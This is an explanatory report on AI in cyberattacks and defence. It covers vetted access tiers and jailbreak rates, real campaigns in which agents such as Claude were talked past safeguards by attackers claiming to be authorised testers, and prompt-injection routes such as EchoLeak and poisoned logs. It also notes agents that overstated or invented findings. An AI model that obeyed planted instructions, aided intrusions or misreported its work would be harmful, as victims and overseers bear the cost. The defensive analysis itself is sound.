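Individuals, companies and governments can apply for OpenAI's Daybreak Blue tier, which covers defensive work such as malware analysis and incident response. Only organisations can apply for Daybreak Red, which covers advanced security assessments and controlled research into flaws. Under the current rules, OpenAI loosens the safeguards on GPT-6 Sol, a less restricted model in the same family, for approved users of either tier. It loosens those on GPT-6.2 Astra, the fastest model on AISI's hardest range, only for Red users. Blue users get fewer refusals from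 the original GPT-6 Astra only if they are inside an organisation that also has Red approval. GPT-6 Cyber, OpenAI's most specialised model, requires both Red approval and a further approval.

Even approved users have the ordinary safeguards until an administrator enables the looser ones for chosen users or projects. The looser safeguards then apply only to requests with Daybreak switched on. OpenAI forbids resale, use by customers and testing without the system owner's authorisation. It also keeps its monitoring and some blocks in place under both tiers. Approval doesn't exempt an organisation from data retention, and it has to negotiate any exemption separately. OpenAI reviews the applications itself, and its programme page describes no role for the US government in them.

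A security company that wants to serve customers can apply to a separate partner programme. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model*, approved firms such as Cloudflare and Cisco can build OpenAI's cyber capabilities into their own products. Through these products, many organisations that have not passed OpenAI's checks themselves can benefit from a strong model.

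OpenAI has measured the effect of Daybreak Blue. The figures below show how often each model completed a task with the ordinary safeguards and with the looser ones.

| Task | GPT-5.6 Sol, ordinary | GPT-5.6 Sol, Blue | GPT-6 Astra, ordinary | GPT-6 Astra, Blue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing an exploit to prove that a flaw is real | 5% | 90% | 2.4% | 92% |
| Simulated attacks to test defences | 8% | 66% | 7.4% | 76.9% |

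With Blue access, both models completed every task in finding, analysing and patching flaws. With the same access, Astra fully completed only 3.5% of a broader set of cyber requests, many of them presumably outside the tier's purpose. OpenAI published these results when it launched Astra, and they help explain why it now offers looser safeguards on Astra only to organisations with Red approval. Defenders can use a working exploit to prove that a flaw needs fixing, but attackers can use the same exploit.

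### When vetting becomes the safeguard

Anthropic tested its access tiers on a complete attack instead of separate tasks. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* reports the results for Claude Opus 5.5 on CyScenarioBench, Irregular's test of long operations. The model attempted each of ten challenges five times under each tier's safeguards.

| Access | Trials blocked | Trials completed |
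|---|---|---|
| None | 50 of 50, all at the first prompt | 0 of 50 |
| Defense Access | 46 of 50 | 4 of 50 |
| Red Team Access | 0 of 50 | 34 of 50 |

The safeguards blocked no trials under Red Team Access, so the 16 failures probably came from the limits of the model's ability. The 68% success rate should be close to what Opus 5.5 would achieve with no safeguards. Help Net Security gives no result for a fully unrestricted version, and the model's trained refusals may have lowered its success rate slightly.

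Under Defense Access, the model succeeded in all four trials that the safeguards did not block. This may be luck, since at a success rate of 68%, four successes in a row would happen about one time in five. The four may also have been the easier challenges, or ones that looked more like defensive work. The classifiers prevented most, but not all, of the damage an impostor could have done with Defense Access. The percentages are rough because repeated attempts at ten challenges are not 50 independent tests, but the gap between 4 and 34 successes is too large to be chance.

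A dishonest user with Red Team Access would therefore face few automatic blocks on this kind of attack. Anthropic still blocks some actions in real time, such as deploying ransomware, but for most offensive work it relies on vetting. How well vetting protects against misuse depends on whether Anthropic has correctly identified the organisation, whether all the organisation's users are honest, and whether anyone else can get into their accounts. Monitoring can reveal abuse and lead Anthropic to withdraw access, but an attack that takes a few hours may be over before anyone reviews it.

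OpenAI recognises the same weakness in its own programme. Its threat model includes attackers who take over a trusted user's account and approved users who go beyond the work they described. In both cases, the account would already have passed the identity checks.

### How well the safeguards hold for everyone else

Astra's refusal rate on OpenAI's cyber jailbreak tests was 91.5%, and Sol's was 59%. These rates don't measure the share of attackers that OpenAI stops. OpenAI tested the models without the classifiers, so a customer would face more protection than the figures show. OpenAI also describes the tests as deliberately difficult, with prompts from automated attackers built to defeat its models, so ordinary malicious requests would probably fail more often.

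But an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of getting past Astra's refusals, 20 attempts would give about an 83% chance of at least one success. Real attempts are not independent, since a method that fails once will often fail again, but the calculation shows why a developer can't rely on refusals alone. OpenAI also runs tests that a model passes only if it withstands every attempt in a series, and reports that Astra did better than earlier models on these too.

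The results for the complete system are more encouraging. The four private organisations that tested Astra with its safeguards on found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious one. Such a jailbreak had to unlock help that OpenAI's policies forbid, and OpenAI judged its severity partly by whether the model could still do the work well. OpenAI's own testers, who could read the model's internal reasoning and the company's private policies, found new jailbreaks that produced help with exploits. OpenAI says it has put measures in place against them.

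These are the closest thing to independent tests of Astra's safeguards, but OpenAI set the criteria and reported the outcome. Comparing developers' safeguards is also difficult because, as Anthropic notes, the industry has no agreed way to describe how serious a jailbreak is. One jailbreak may produce a minor answer while another gives access to a wide range of dangerous help, so a simple count is of little use.

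In Anthropic's tier test, safeguards stopped all 50 attacks by a user without special access. Help Net Security doesn't mention any attempt to disguise those requests, so the result mainly shows that direct requests fail. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic acknowledged that it had not yet built safeguards robust enough to prevent misuse of Mythos's cyber abilities, and that it knew of no other developer that had.

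Developers also restrict individual accounts. OpenAI can make a model refuse more requests from a user it considers risky, or suspend the account. Anthropic banned 832 accounts for breaking its cyber rules between March 2025 and March 2026. That figure doesn't measure what share of attackers Anthropic catches. A banned user can try to return under another name or use someone else's account.

### Stolen access

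Criminals who use other people's access to AI models often break into a company's cloud account and run models at the company's expense, a crime known as LLMjacking. Google's security firm Mandiant responded to several such incidents in 2026. Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits*, an account of Google's November 2026 report, says that fraudulent charges passed $100,000 in a single day in some cases and reached $1 million in the worst cases before anyone stopped the abuse. In one incident, a network of hijacked computers used leaked credentials to send millions of requests to models in about 24 hours, until someone revoked the credentials.

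Thieves can use the access themselves or sell it. Google describes underground shops, which it calls "LLM Mixers", that offer leading models and jailbroken ones for $0.10 to $25 per million tokens. At those prices, a run of 100 million tokens, the most AISI allowed on The Last Ones, would cost $10 to $2,500. Anthropic's list price for Mythos Preview was $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. The wide range of resale prices suggests that buyers get very different things, and they have no reliable way to check which model they are using.

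A stolen key gives the thief whatever access the victim had, which for most companies means a model with the ordinary refusals and classifiers. It also hides the thief's identity, because the requests appear to the developer to come from the victim, who pays for them. If the developer closes the account, the victim loses service and the thief can move on to another stolen key.

A key from an organisation with vetted access would be more dangerous, because the buyer would also get that organisation's looser safeguards. Help Net Security doesn't report whether any of the access on sale came from such an organisation. Anthropic's rules for its programme reduce this risk, because a key that expires within seven days is worth less to a reseller. From 15 December 2026, even Defense Access will no longer allow long-lived keys.

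Stealing the model itself would be more serious, because the thief could run it outside the developer's safeguards. Anthropic judged that Mythos was capable enough to attract well-resourced attackers. In April 2026, it began prioritizing a company-wide effort to strengthen its security over other work, including research where necessary.

### Open-weight models

Anyone can get the weights of an open model without stealing them. AISI found in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that the best open models were 4 to 7 months behind closed ones on cyber tasks. In AISI's internal tests, open models released between January and September 2025 had trailed by 6 to 10 months.

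AISI estimated how far open models lag behind closed ones by comparing each open model's release date with that of a closed model that performed about as well. It first used 70 self-contained tasks, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2, an open model from June 2026, matched Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which had come out four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro, another open model, matched Claude Opus 4.5, which had come out five months before it.

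AISI then gave each model ten runs at The Last Ones, a cyber range that simulates a corporate network. GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, which is almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was also seven months older and had not been among the strongest closed models for cyber work. Open models therefore seem to be further behind on long attacks than on single tasks. AISI treats this comparison as weaker evidence, partly because it has far fewer ranges than tasks. It also can't tell whether a model that stalls on a range lacks hacking skill or the ability to follow a long plan.

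The open models were much cheaper. At advertised prices, a 100-million-token run on a range cost about $85 with either Opus model, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker who can make 70 attempts with DeepSeek for the price of one with Opus may accept a lower success rate, at least against targets where a failed attempt has no consequences.

If the same lag applied to later models, open-weight models would match Mythos Preview between August and November 2026, and GPT-6 Astra between January and April 2027. AISI cautions against reading its result as a forecast of this. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 brought some of the largest jumps in cyber ability it had measured, and open developers may or may not reproduce them on the same schedule. The estimate also rests on only two open models, and AISI had not yet tested a third, Kimi K3. The estimate may slightly understate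 what open models can do, because AISI made no special effort to improve their performance. The projection is roughly consistent with Haigh's expectation for 2027.

When an open model catches up, its developer will not be able to restrict it the way Anthropic and OpenAI restrict theirs, because classifiers, monitoring and account bans don't apply to a copy running on private hardware. The developer can train the model to refuse harmful requests before release, but AISI says users with the weights can often reverse this training easily. In AISI's tests, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro had few working safeguards to begin with, and V4-Pro's occasional refusals did not prevent the evaluation.

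A developer can't undo the release either. If researchers discover a dangerous ability after thousands of people have downloaded a model, the developer can remove the model from its website, but existing copies will keep working and their owners can share them. A company that has lost control of a vetted account can at least close the account.

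## What have attackers done with AI models so far?

In September 2025, Anthropic closed the accounts of a group that had been using its hosted Claude models to spy on companies and governments. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which it calls GTG-1002. The group tried to break into about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

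### An espionage campaign with human approval

GTG-1002 built its attack framework around Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The framework split each attack into small technical tasks and gave them to several copies of Claude working in parallel. These copies mostly ran ordinary open-source hacking tools. To get past Claude's safeguards, the attackers claimed to be security professionals carrying out authorised tests.

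In cases Anthropic had reported a few months earlier, people still directed the operations closely. This time Claude looked for weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them, tested stolen credentials, moved between machines and sorted the stolen data by its intelligence value. People chose the targets and approved the first break-in, the use of stolen credentials and the final choice of data to take. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours to find and exploit a flaw, and the human operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the attack.

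Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. The company based this on the speed, volume and pattern of the activity, so the figure measures the amount of work, not its importance. Approving a break-in took a person only minutes, but the attack could not go ahead without that approval. Ordinary scanning tools also perform thousands of steps unaided, so we can't judge how much AI added from the share of automated work alone.

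Claude also frequently overstated its findings and occasionally made them up, for example by reporting credentials that did not work or treating public information as an important discovery. The attackers had to check its results, which Anthropic considers an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

Outsiders can check very little of this account. Anthropic names no victims, does not explain why it blames the Chinese state, and publishes no technical indicators, such as the addresses of the attackers' servers, that other security teams could search for in their own records. It shared information with affected organisations and the authorities, but other readers have to take the attribution and the number of intrusions on trust. The description of how the attackers used Claude is the most credible part because Anthropic had direct evidence of it, although it could not see what they did without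 Claude.

A campaign in Mexico is better corroborated. The security company Trend Micro found that a group it calls SHADOW-AETHER-040 compromised six government bodies there between 27 December 2025 and 4 January 2026. According to leaked conversations, an AI agent supported the group from initial access to lateral movement, and in some cases the group stole data. Trend Micro matched the conversations to two other published accounts, one of which included technical indicators. It is less clear how much the agent did without direction.

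### Agents that pursue a goal

By the middle of 2026, some attackers were giving AI agents a goal and letting them pursue it with few human approvals. Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks* (2026) describes a case that Mandiant investigated. An attacker, probably after money, broke into an organisation's cloud systems and used them as a base. The attacker then used an AI coding chatbot and written instructions to plan, build and run a mass theft of credentials in less than six hours. The agents managed the scanning, fixed problems as they arose and collected thousands of credentials belonging to other organisations.

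In July 2026, attackers used AI agents to attack Taiwan's government for about four days. The Israeli security company Dream discovered the operation through an online archive of 1,395 files and published its findings in August. Tom's Hardware's *Suspected China-linked hackers used AI ...* reports that the attackers combined Hermes and OpenClaw, two freely available agent programs that weren't made for hacking, and ran up to eight agents at once. The agents mapped 21 government systems, ranked possible routes into them, and searched online for alternatives when one failed. They compromised at least 85 accounts and copied more than 2,500 personnel records. The attackers then targeted the nuclear safety agency and at least seven energy companies. Dream could not tell which AI model the attackers used.

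Dream's researchers described this as the first end-to-end autonomous attack on a government. Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs, however, found a mixture of manual work and agent-assisted attacks, according to The Straits Times' *Taiwan says it was targeted in AI-driven hacking campaign in July*. Kevin Surace, head of the security company TokenCore, calls the operation "near-autonomous" in SC Media's *Taiwan confirms AI-assisted cyberattack on government systems*, because people still chose the targets, set the objectives and assembled the framework. In TechRadar's *World-first autonomous ‘end-to-end’ AI attack against Taiwan tied to Chinese hackers* (2026), Collin Hogue-Spears of the security company Black Duck says that every confirmed route into the systems relied on well-known failures, such as weak identity checks.

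The evidence that Taiwan was the victim is fairly strong. The ministry confirmed that it had detected an attack with AI agents in July, and its description fits Dream's. The evidence linking the attack to China is much weaker. Dream inferred a high probability of a Chinese connection because the operators wrote to each other in Simplified Chinese, the script used in mainland China. But people elsewhere use it too, and an attacker can plant misleading text. Even if the operators were Chinese, that wouldn't establish that a state had sent them. Dream did not name a group or government. Focus Taiwan's *AI agents used in cyberattacks on Taiwan government websites* (2026) reports that the ministry said the attack came from overseas but did not disclose where. Dream also declined to share its data with Reuters, which makes its count of stolen accounts and records hard to check.

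### ARTEX and other ready-made frameworks

GTG-1002 had to build its own attack framework, but since July 2026 attackers have been able to download one called ARTEX. A developer known as Autumn-27 published it as an open-source tool for penetration testing, in which testers attack an organisation's systems with its permission to find weaknesses. The user sets a goal, and agents plan and carry out the steps. ARTEX doesn't include a model, so the user connects it to one or more outside models.

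Help Net Security's *ARTEX goes from pentesting tool to attacker staple in three months* (2026) reports that attackers began using the pentesting tool ARTEX within weeks. The developer withdrew the code in October and denied any involvement in the attacks. By then, users had made more than 12,000 copies, and new versions were circulating under other names.

On 13 November, the FBI warned that attackers had been using ARTEX since at least August against organisations in finance, government, defence, energy, healthcare and other sectors. Some intrusions went from initial targeting to privileged access in under three hours, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX* (2026). The FBI also believes that ARTEX lets people with little expertise carry out sophisticated attacks, and that it is particularly effective against neglected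 systems such as supplier portals.

IT-Online's *How autonomous agents are being carrying out attacks* (2026) summarises research by the security company Check Point, which found ten ARTEX installations whose operators had left their databases open to the internet. The table lists one campaign from that research and the main campaigns that Microsoft, CrowdStrike and the FBI have described.

| User | Target | What happened | Known result |
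|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown, probably after money | South Korean financial firms | Attackers used ARTEX to break in and copy data | Theft of about 67,000 people's personal data |
| Unnamed attackers | Microsoft cloud customers | Agents searched public code for leaked secrets and used the ones that worked | Theft of stored keys and secrets, in one case within five minutes of starting the search |
| Storm-0940, which Microsoft calls Chinese state-aligned | Customers of ConnectWise Cloud Backup | Attackers compromised the service and tried to sign in to more than 2,250 customer environments | Number of successful sign-ins unclear |
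| VAPOR PANDA, which CrowdStrike links to China | More than 200 organisations in 11 days, mostly in government and defence | Agents attacked while a person steered them at key decisions | Confirmed activity inside nine organisations |
| Unnamed operator | Cryptocurrency businesses | Agents worked on 292 objectives with no further prompts | No money earned |

Some reports have exaggerated the ConnectWise case. Infosecurity Magazine writes that the compromise gave access to more than 2,250 customer environments. NDTV Profit's *AI-Powered Hacking Threat* (2026) and IBTimes UK's *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using AI to Automate Attacks* (2026) describe the same figure as attempted sign-ins, which matches Microsoft's account. IBTimes UK adds that the FBI does not name any hospital or government department that attackers breached with ARTEX.

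The open databases show most clearly what the operators did. Check Point found that many operators set a goal and then only checked on progress or changed a priority. In the cryptocurrency campaign, the agents exchanged 400,791 messages and reported 230 findings. They discovered serious weaknesses, but sometimes mistook a normal server response for a successful theft. The campaign's operator had given them no further instructions, so nobody corrected them. GTG-1002's operators had to catch similar errors by checking Claude's results.

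VAPOR PANDA kept a person involved and got further, although CrowdStrike confirmed activity inside fewer than 5% of the targets. The true number of break-ins could be higher. Even a success rate below 5% may be enough for a spy agency, since each attempt costs little and one ministry's files could justify the whole campaign.

Most operators in Check Point's sample used Chinese models, most often from DeepSeek's inexpensive Flash family. Only three of the ten installations had American models. Check Point saw safeguards interfere with only one operator, who was using Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. That operator switched to more permissive Chinese models and continued the attack.

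Attackers have several alternatives to ARTEX. Rediff's *Google Detects First AI-Led Autonomous Cyberattack* (2026) reports that Google saw one of them, CAIRN, in intrusions against organisations including American aerospace companies. Another attacker adapted the PentAGI framework and used it from late August to early October 2026 to scan organisations across Asia for weaknesses. Google's researchers consider the current use of such tools unsophisticated but effective. In one case, attackers went from a compromised account to deep access in 15 minutes.

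### Exploits written from patches

In September 2026, Google said it had not yet seen attackers use fully autonomous pipelines against real targets. Two months later, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reported that attackers' use of agents had crossed "a significant threshold". Its evidence included exploit_agent, a framework Google found on a server its operator had left exposed.

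Help Net Security reports that the framework connected several agents to both frontier models and models running locally. When the maker of a popular web application announced a patch, the agents compared the code before and after the patch, looked for the flaw, wrote an exploit and launched it, all without human direction. Skilled attackers could already work backwards from a patch to the flaw it fixes, but automating the process leaves defenders less time to install the patch.

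Someone still had to build the framework and pay for or steal its access to models. That person probably also chose the targets, because the data from victims suggests an interest in French media, entertainment and education websites. Comments in a configuration file were in Russian, but that is no better evidence of who was responsible than the Simplified Chinese in the Taiwan case.

The server also held stolen data and scripts for later stages of an intrusion. Help Net Security doesn't mention the number of victims or whether the automated exploits led to the thefts. One label in the configuration file described exploit_agent as a "pilot", so the operator may still have been testing it.

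Google claims that attackers automated the discovery and exploitation of flaws without a person in the loop, but not that they automated a whole operation, from choosing a victim to extracting something valuable. The headline of TechRadar's *Google claims it has seen the first fully autonomous cyberattack* (2026) therefore goes further than Google's evidence. Google still expects sophisticated, fully autonomous attacks to emerge in the next three to six months, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Fully Autonomous Agentic Attacks Are Three Months Away, Google Warns*.

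### Has AI caused the rise in zero-day attacks?

Google counted an average of 8 exploited zero-days a month in 2025 and 11 a month between January and August 2026. It counted 22 in August. The timing fits the spread of more capable models, but much of the rise comes from August. Without that month, the 2026 average would be between 9 and 10. A single month can be high because one group used several flaws together or because investigators uncovered an old campaign.

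The count also includes only attacks that someone noticed. If more defenders search for intrusions, or search with better tools, they will find more zero-days even if attackers use no more than before. An exploit also doesn't usually come with evidence of how its author wrote it. Even for finding flaws, public records have no standard way to mark AI's role, as Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026) points out.

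There is some direct evidence that criminals have used AI to develop zero-day exploits. In May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group reported the first one it believed an attacker had developed this way. The criminals planned to use it against many victims at once, but Google may have stopped them by finding the flaw first. This case makes it plausible that AI contributed to the later rise, but one case isn't enough to estimate how much.

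AI may be having a larger effect on n-days. Google recorded 141 exploited flaws of all kinds in the first eight months of 2026 (nearly 18 a month), compared with 127 in the whole of 2025 (about 11 a month). Google's researchers think that most of the increase came from n-days, and they say it is "possible" that AI makes it easier for attackers to turn patches and public announcements into exploits. The exploit_agent case supports this explanation, as does an August campaign against the print-management program PaperCut. It began four days after the flaws became public and hit hundreds of organisations, and TechRadar reports that the attacker probably used AI to build the exploits and the list of targets.

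However, attackers also had many more flaws to choose from. Monthly disclosures rose from 5,045 in January to 10,740 in August, and attackers exploited only about one in 431 of the flaws disclosed during the year. Defenders' use of AI may be adding to the number of disclosed flaws. In one case, an AI research agent found a serious flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-access software, and a group of attackers exploited it within four days of its disclosure. Five more groups followed within a week. Even if none of the attackers used AI, it contributed to these attacks by helping to uncover the flaw.

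### How representative are the known cases?

Many of the best-documented cases became public because the attackers were careless. Google found exploit_agent on an exposed server, Check Point read databases that ARTEX operators had left open, and Dream recovered an archive of the Taiwan operation. The Mexican evidence includes leaked conversations. A group that protects its servers would leave much less for researchers to find. The known cases therefore probably make attackers who use AI look clumsier than they are as a group, and may not include the most capable ones.

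The tools add to this bias. Google says the current frameworks "trade stealth for velocity", so their traffic is relatively easy to notice. A state group that used AI only to plan an intrusion and carried it out slowly by hand might leave no sign that AI was involved.

Companies also see mainly what happens on their own platforms and to their own customers. Google, for example, disabled the accounts of a Chinese espionage group that was using its Gemini model to design an attack framework. If more attackers move to open-weight models, reports from American developers will cover less of their activity.

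Decoy systems can fill part of the gap. IBTimes UK reports that Amazon used them to record agents, probably running on ARTEX, that were searching for credentials to commercial AI models. The agents also claimed successes on other organisations' systems, but Amazon couldn't verify those claims. Claude and the ARTEX agents were often wrong about what they had achieved, so researchers should be just as careful with any agent's record of its own work and give more weight to evidence such as stolen files in an archive.

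Many of the companies that publish these reports also sell defences. Google recommended its own Gemini models for defence in its November report, and Anthropic ended its account of GTG-1002 by arguing that Claude is crucial to cyber defence. This gives the companies an incentive to stress how new an attack is, though it isn't a reason to dismiss their findings. Taiwan's ministry had less to gain from calling the attack autonomous, and its more cautious description is probably safer to rely on.

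John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google Threat Intelligence Group, says in ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI* that every attacker now probably uses AI in some way. If he is right, the number of attacks that involve AI will soon matter less than what AI changed in each one. Hultquist told Hindustan Times that attackers are still mostly going after known, unfixed problems, "just with much greater speed and scale". The cases support this. The attackers in Taiwan relied on familiar security failures, the ARTEX users often started from leaked secrets, and exploit_agent needed a patch to work from. Google also describes suspected North Korean attackers who tampered with victims' coding agents, which is agent compromise rather than model misuse.

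No one has measured how many of these intrusions would have failed, or never started, without AI. The evidence that AI saves attackers time is stronger, since several independent investigators have described intrusions that took minutes or hours. A company that takes two weeks to install a patch is in more danger than it was a year ago, even if attackers haven't learned any new techniques.

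## How does an attacker take over someone else's AI agent?

An attacker can sometimes take over an AI agent the victim already runs instead of using their own account or model. That agent may hold working passwords and have permission to use them. To turn it against its owner, the attacker has to change something the agent depends on, such as the text it reads, a tool it uses or the settings it starts with.

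### Why a model follows a stranger's instructions

When a user asks an agent to summarise a web page, the software around the model joins the developer's standing instructions, the user's request and the text of the page into one sequence of tokens. The model is trained to follow instructions and chooses its next action based on the whole sequence, so an instruction that an attacker plants on the page can have the same effect as one the user typed. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) notes in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* that models don't behave identically every time, so planted text that fails once may work on the next attempt.

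Willison coined the term "prompt injection" by analogy with SQL injection, an older attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the user's text to the database separately. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) explains that the usual checks don't carry over to prompts, because free-form language has no fixed structure for a program to check. A request for the latest project files is normal in a colleague's email, but the same words in a stranger's email may be an attack.

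### The confused deputy

An agent that obeys a stranger is dangerous mainly because it acts with its owner's permissions. Security researchers have long called a program in this position a "confused deputy". Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* describes a compiler, a program that translates source code, at a company that rented out computer time. The operators let the compiler write to its own directory so it could save usage statistics there, but the directory also held the company's billing records. Users could name a file for the compiler's debugging output, and one of them gave the name of the billing file. The compiler overwrote the records because it had permission to change that file, even though the user did not.

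Hardy traces the problem to the compiler's two sources of authority, the user who ran it and the operators who installed it. The compiler had no way to specify which authority it was using when it opened a file. His remedy was the capability, a reference that both identifies a file and grants permission to use it. Under this system, the user would have had to supply a capability for the billing file, and he didn't have one.

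An agent is a more dangerous deputy than Hardy's compiler because an attacker can ask it to look for whatever is valuable, while the compiler's user had to know the billing file's name. An agent may also hold many permissions and choose among them after reading text from people who have none. Capabilities still help, since an owner can give an agent access to one folder instead of a whole computer. But they can't fully solve the problem when a single job requires both a confidential file and an outsider's email, because the owner must then grant access to both.

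### Three conditions for theft

An attacker could use an agent to steal data if the agent can access private data, reads content the attacker can influence, and can send information out. Willison calls this combination the "lethal trifecta". An owner can prevent this kind of theft by removing any one of the three. A single tool can supply all of them. Willison cites a tool for the code-hosting site GitHub that could read public reports written by anyone, open private code and publish changes.

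Researchers had demonstrated such leaks in more than a dozen products by June 2025, beginning with ChatGPT in April 2023. Willison writes that vendors fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by blocking the route the data took out. The models could still follow planted instructions. Users who combine tools from different vendors therefore remain exposed, because no single vendor controls the combination.

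The three conditions apply only to theft. To delete files or redirect a company's email, an attacker only needs an agent that reads untrusted content and has permission to make the change. The agent doesn't have to read secrets or send anything out.

### EchoLeak: from an email to leaked data

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions using their emails and files. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security found a way for an outsider to make it leak that material, and called the flaw EchoLeak. The outsider could email an employee but had no Copilot login or other access to the organisation.

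The attack email read like normal business correspondence. When the employee later asked Copilot a question about work, Copilot searched for relevant material and retrieved the email along with the organisation's own documents. The model followed the instructions planted in the email and put sensitive details into its answer in a form that made the employee's software send them to the attacker's server. The researchers had to get past several of Microsoft's protections, including a classifier for prompt injection. The employee didn't have to click on anything and would have noticed at most what looked like a broken link or image.

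Aim Security reported the flaw privately, and Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May 2025, a month before the public disclosure. Microsoft found no evidence that attackers had used it. Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first real-world exploit of its kind, but "real-world" refers to the product, not to any victims. Researchers had found a similar flaw in the same product in February 2024. According to *Trust No AI* (2024), that attack also began with an email and collected information from the user's inbox. Unlike EchoLeak, it worked only if the user clicked a link, so a careful employee might have stopped it.

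### Six routes into an agent

Email is one of many ways to reach an agent. The table sets out the main routes, including some that don't involve prompt injection.

| Route | What the attacker supplies | What the agent does | Possible effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injected content | Text in an email, web page, document or log | Treats the text as part of its task | Leaks data or changes a system |
| Poisoned tool or extension | A tool with a hostile description or hostile code | Loads the tool and uses it in ordinary work | Hands over secrets or runs the attacker's code |
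| Altered configuration | A changed settings or instruction file | Loads the file when it starts | Runs the attacker's commands in every session |
| Tainted memory | A hostile entry in the agent's saved notes | Retrieves the entry during a later task | Causes harm long after the attacker's last contact |
| Stolen credentials | The owner's key or login | Accepts the attacker as its user | Exposes conversations and works at the owner's expense |
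| Message from another agent | Instructions relayed by an agent that has read hostile text | Treats them as a reliable finding | Spreads the compromise to an agent with more permissions |

Even a request that a company's defences block can carry injected content. The Israeli startup Tenet Security demonstrated this on 9 August 2026 at DEF CON, a hacker conference in Las Vegas. SecurityWeek's *‘Ghostjacking’ Attack Uses Poisoned Logs to Turn AI Agents Bad* describes the attack on customers of Cloudflare, which filters traffic to websites. The attacker sends a request that Cloudflare blocks but logs word for word. Later, an analyst asks an agent to review the blocked requests. The agent treats the planted text as a problem to fix, changes the records that direct the company's web traffic and email, and reports the problem as resolved. The traffic then goes to the attacker.

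Tenet says this worked in nine out of ten attempts against Claude Code. According to SC Media's *‘GhostJacking’ attack turns error logs into indirect prompt injections*, the agent was running Claude Sonnet 4.6. In another demonstration, the coding agent Cursor had permission both to read the logs and to change the company's settings. With only read access, it could still have given the analyst a misleading report, but it couldn't have redirected the traffic.

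Tenet found at least 48 organisations with a potentially vulnerable set-up, including six in the Fortune 500. Infosecurity Magazine's *“Ghostjacking” Exploits AI Agents’ Trusted Access to Evade Firewall Controls* describes half of the Fortune 500 as vulnerable. That figure appears to be based on the share of these companies using Cloudflare (42%) or the monitoring service Datadog (48%). A company can use either without letting an agent read its logs and act on them, so Tenet's count is a better guide to known exposure.

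Tenet's attack through Sentry, a service that records software errors, used messages between agents. Sentry's own agent, Seer, read a fake error report and presented the attacker's proposed fix as its own conclusion. A coding agent accepted that conclusion and ran the attacker's code. Callahan reports in *Agentjacking at DEF CON 34* that Sentry declined to fix the root cause. Such a fix is difficult because an error log is useful only if it records what happened, including text that an outsider supplied. The agent's owner can more easily prevent the attack by limiting what the agent can do after reading the log.

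An attacker can put instructions in a tool's description, which tells the model when and how to use the tool. A tool poisoned this way may contain no malicious code. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find a New AI Attack Path* reports on an Ox Security study of 542,207 software components between July and October 2026. Of the tool servers that Ox flagged as suspicious, 22% contained prompt injection or poisoned tools, while 16% ran code during installation or loading. For flagged agent skills, which are packages of instructions for particular kinds of work, the figures were 26% and zero. A scanner that looks only for malicious code would miss attacks that rely only on instructions. The percentages cover only flagged components, so they don't show how common hostile tools are overall.

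A browser extension can also hijack an agent by imitating the user. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) describes research by Manifold Security on Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser assistant. Another extension could start one of the assistant's nine built-in tasks and make it read the user's Gmail, documents and calendar, because the assistant didn't check that a click came from a person. Manifold considered the flaw more severe if the user had allowed the assistant to act without asking.

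An attacker can use a project's configuration files to influence a coding agent before the user types a prompt, according to Datadog research cited by Maher (2026) in *The one about AI guardrails, container escapes, and supply-chain trust*. A programmer who downloads a stranger's project may therefore be at risk as soon as the agent opens it.

The evidence for attacks through memory and between agents comes mostly from laboratories. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) reviews experiments in which researchers planted entries in an agent's memory that later changed how it used its tools. In another experiment, a single message infected one agent and spread to several others. Matsuoka found no documented case of a destructive outbreak through a commercial memory service. *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* (Baek, Abuadbba and colleagues,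 2026) reviews 66 studies and closely examines 22 that published their code or other materials. Most of these 22 tested single agents, and fewer covered attacks that persist over time or involve complex groups of agents. These attacks are plausible, but there is little basis for estimating how often they would succeed in ordinary use.

Criminals have already tried to steal the credentials of coding agents. In October 2025, the security company Safety found a fake Claude Code package on npm, a site from which programmers download JavaScript software. MyBroadband's *Claude Code trojan found in NPM* (2025) reports that the package appeared to work normally because it contained the real program. Three added files intercepted prompts, conversations and login data. Safety's initial analysis suggested that the attacker could also run commands through the victim's Claude. Such an attack would give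 a thief more than the free model use that LLMjacking provides, because a programmer's conversations with a coding agent often contain details of the employer's systems.

### What attackers have done with victims' agents

In most of the confirmed cases, the attacker was already running ordinary malicious code on the victim's machine and used the agent to extend the attack. In August 2025, for example, attackers compromised Nx, a package of tools for building software. Their malware stole credentials and published them through the victims' own GitHub accounts. According to Matsuoka, it also looked for Claude, Gemini and Amazon Q command-line tools and tried to run them without the usual approvals to help find sensitive files. The agents were confused deputies in Hardy's sense, because they had the programmer's permissions but received instructions from the malware.

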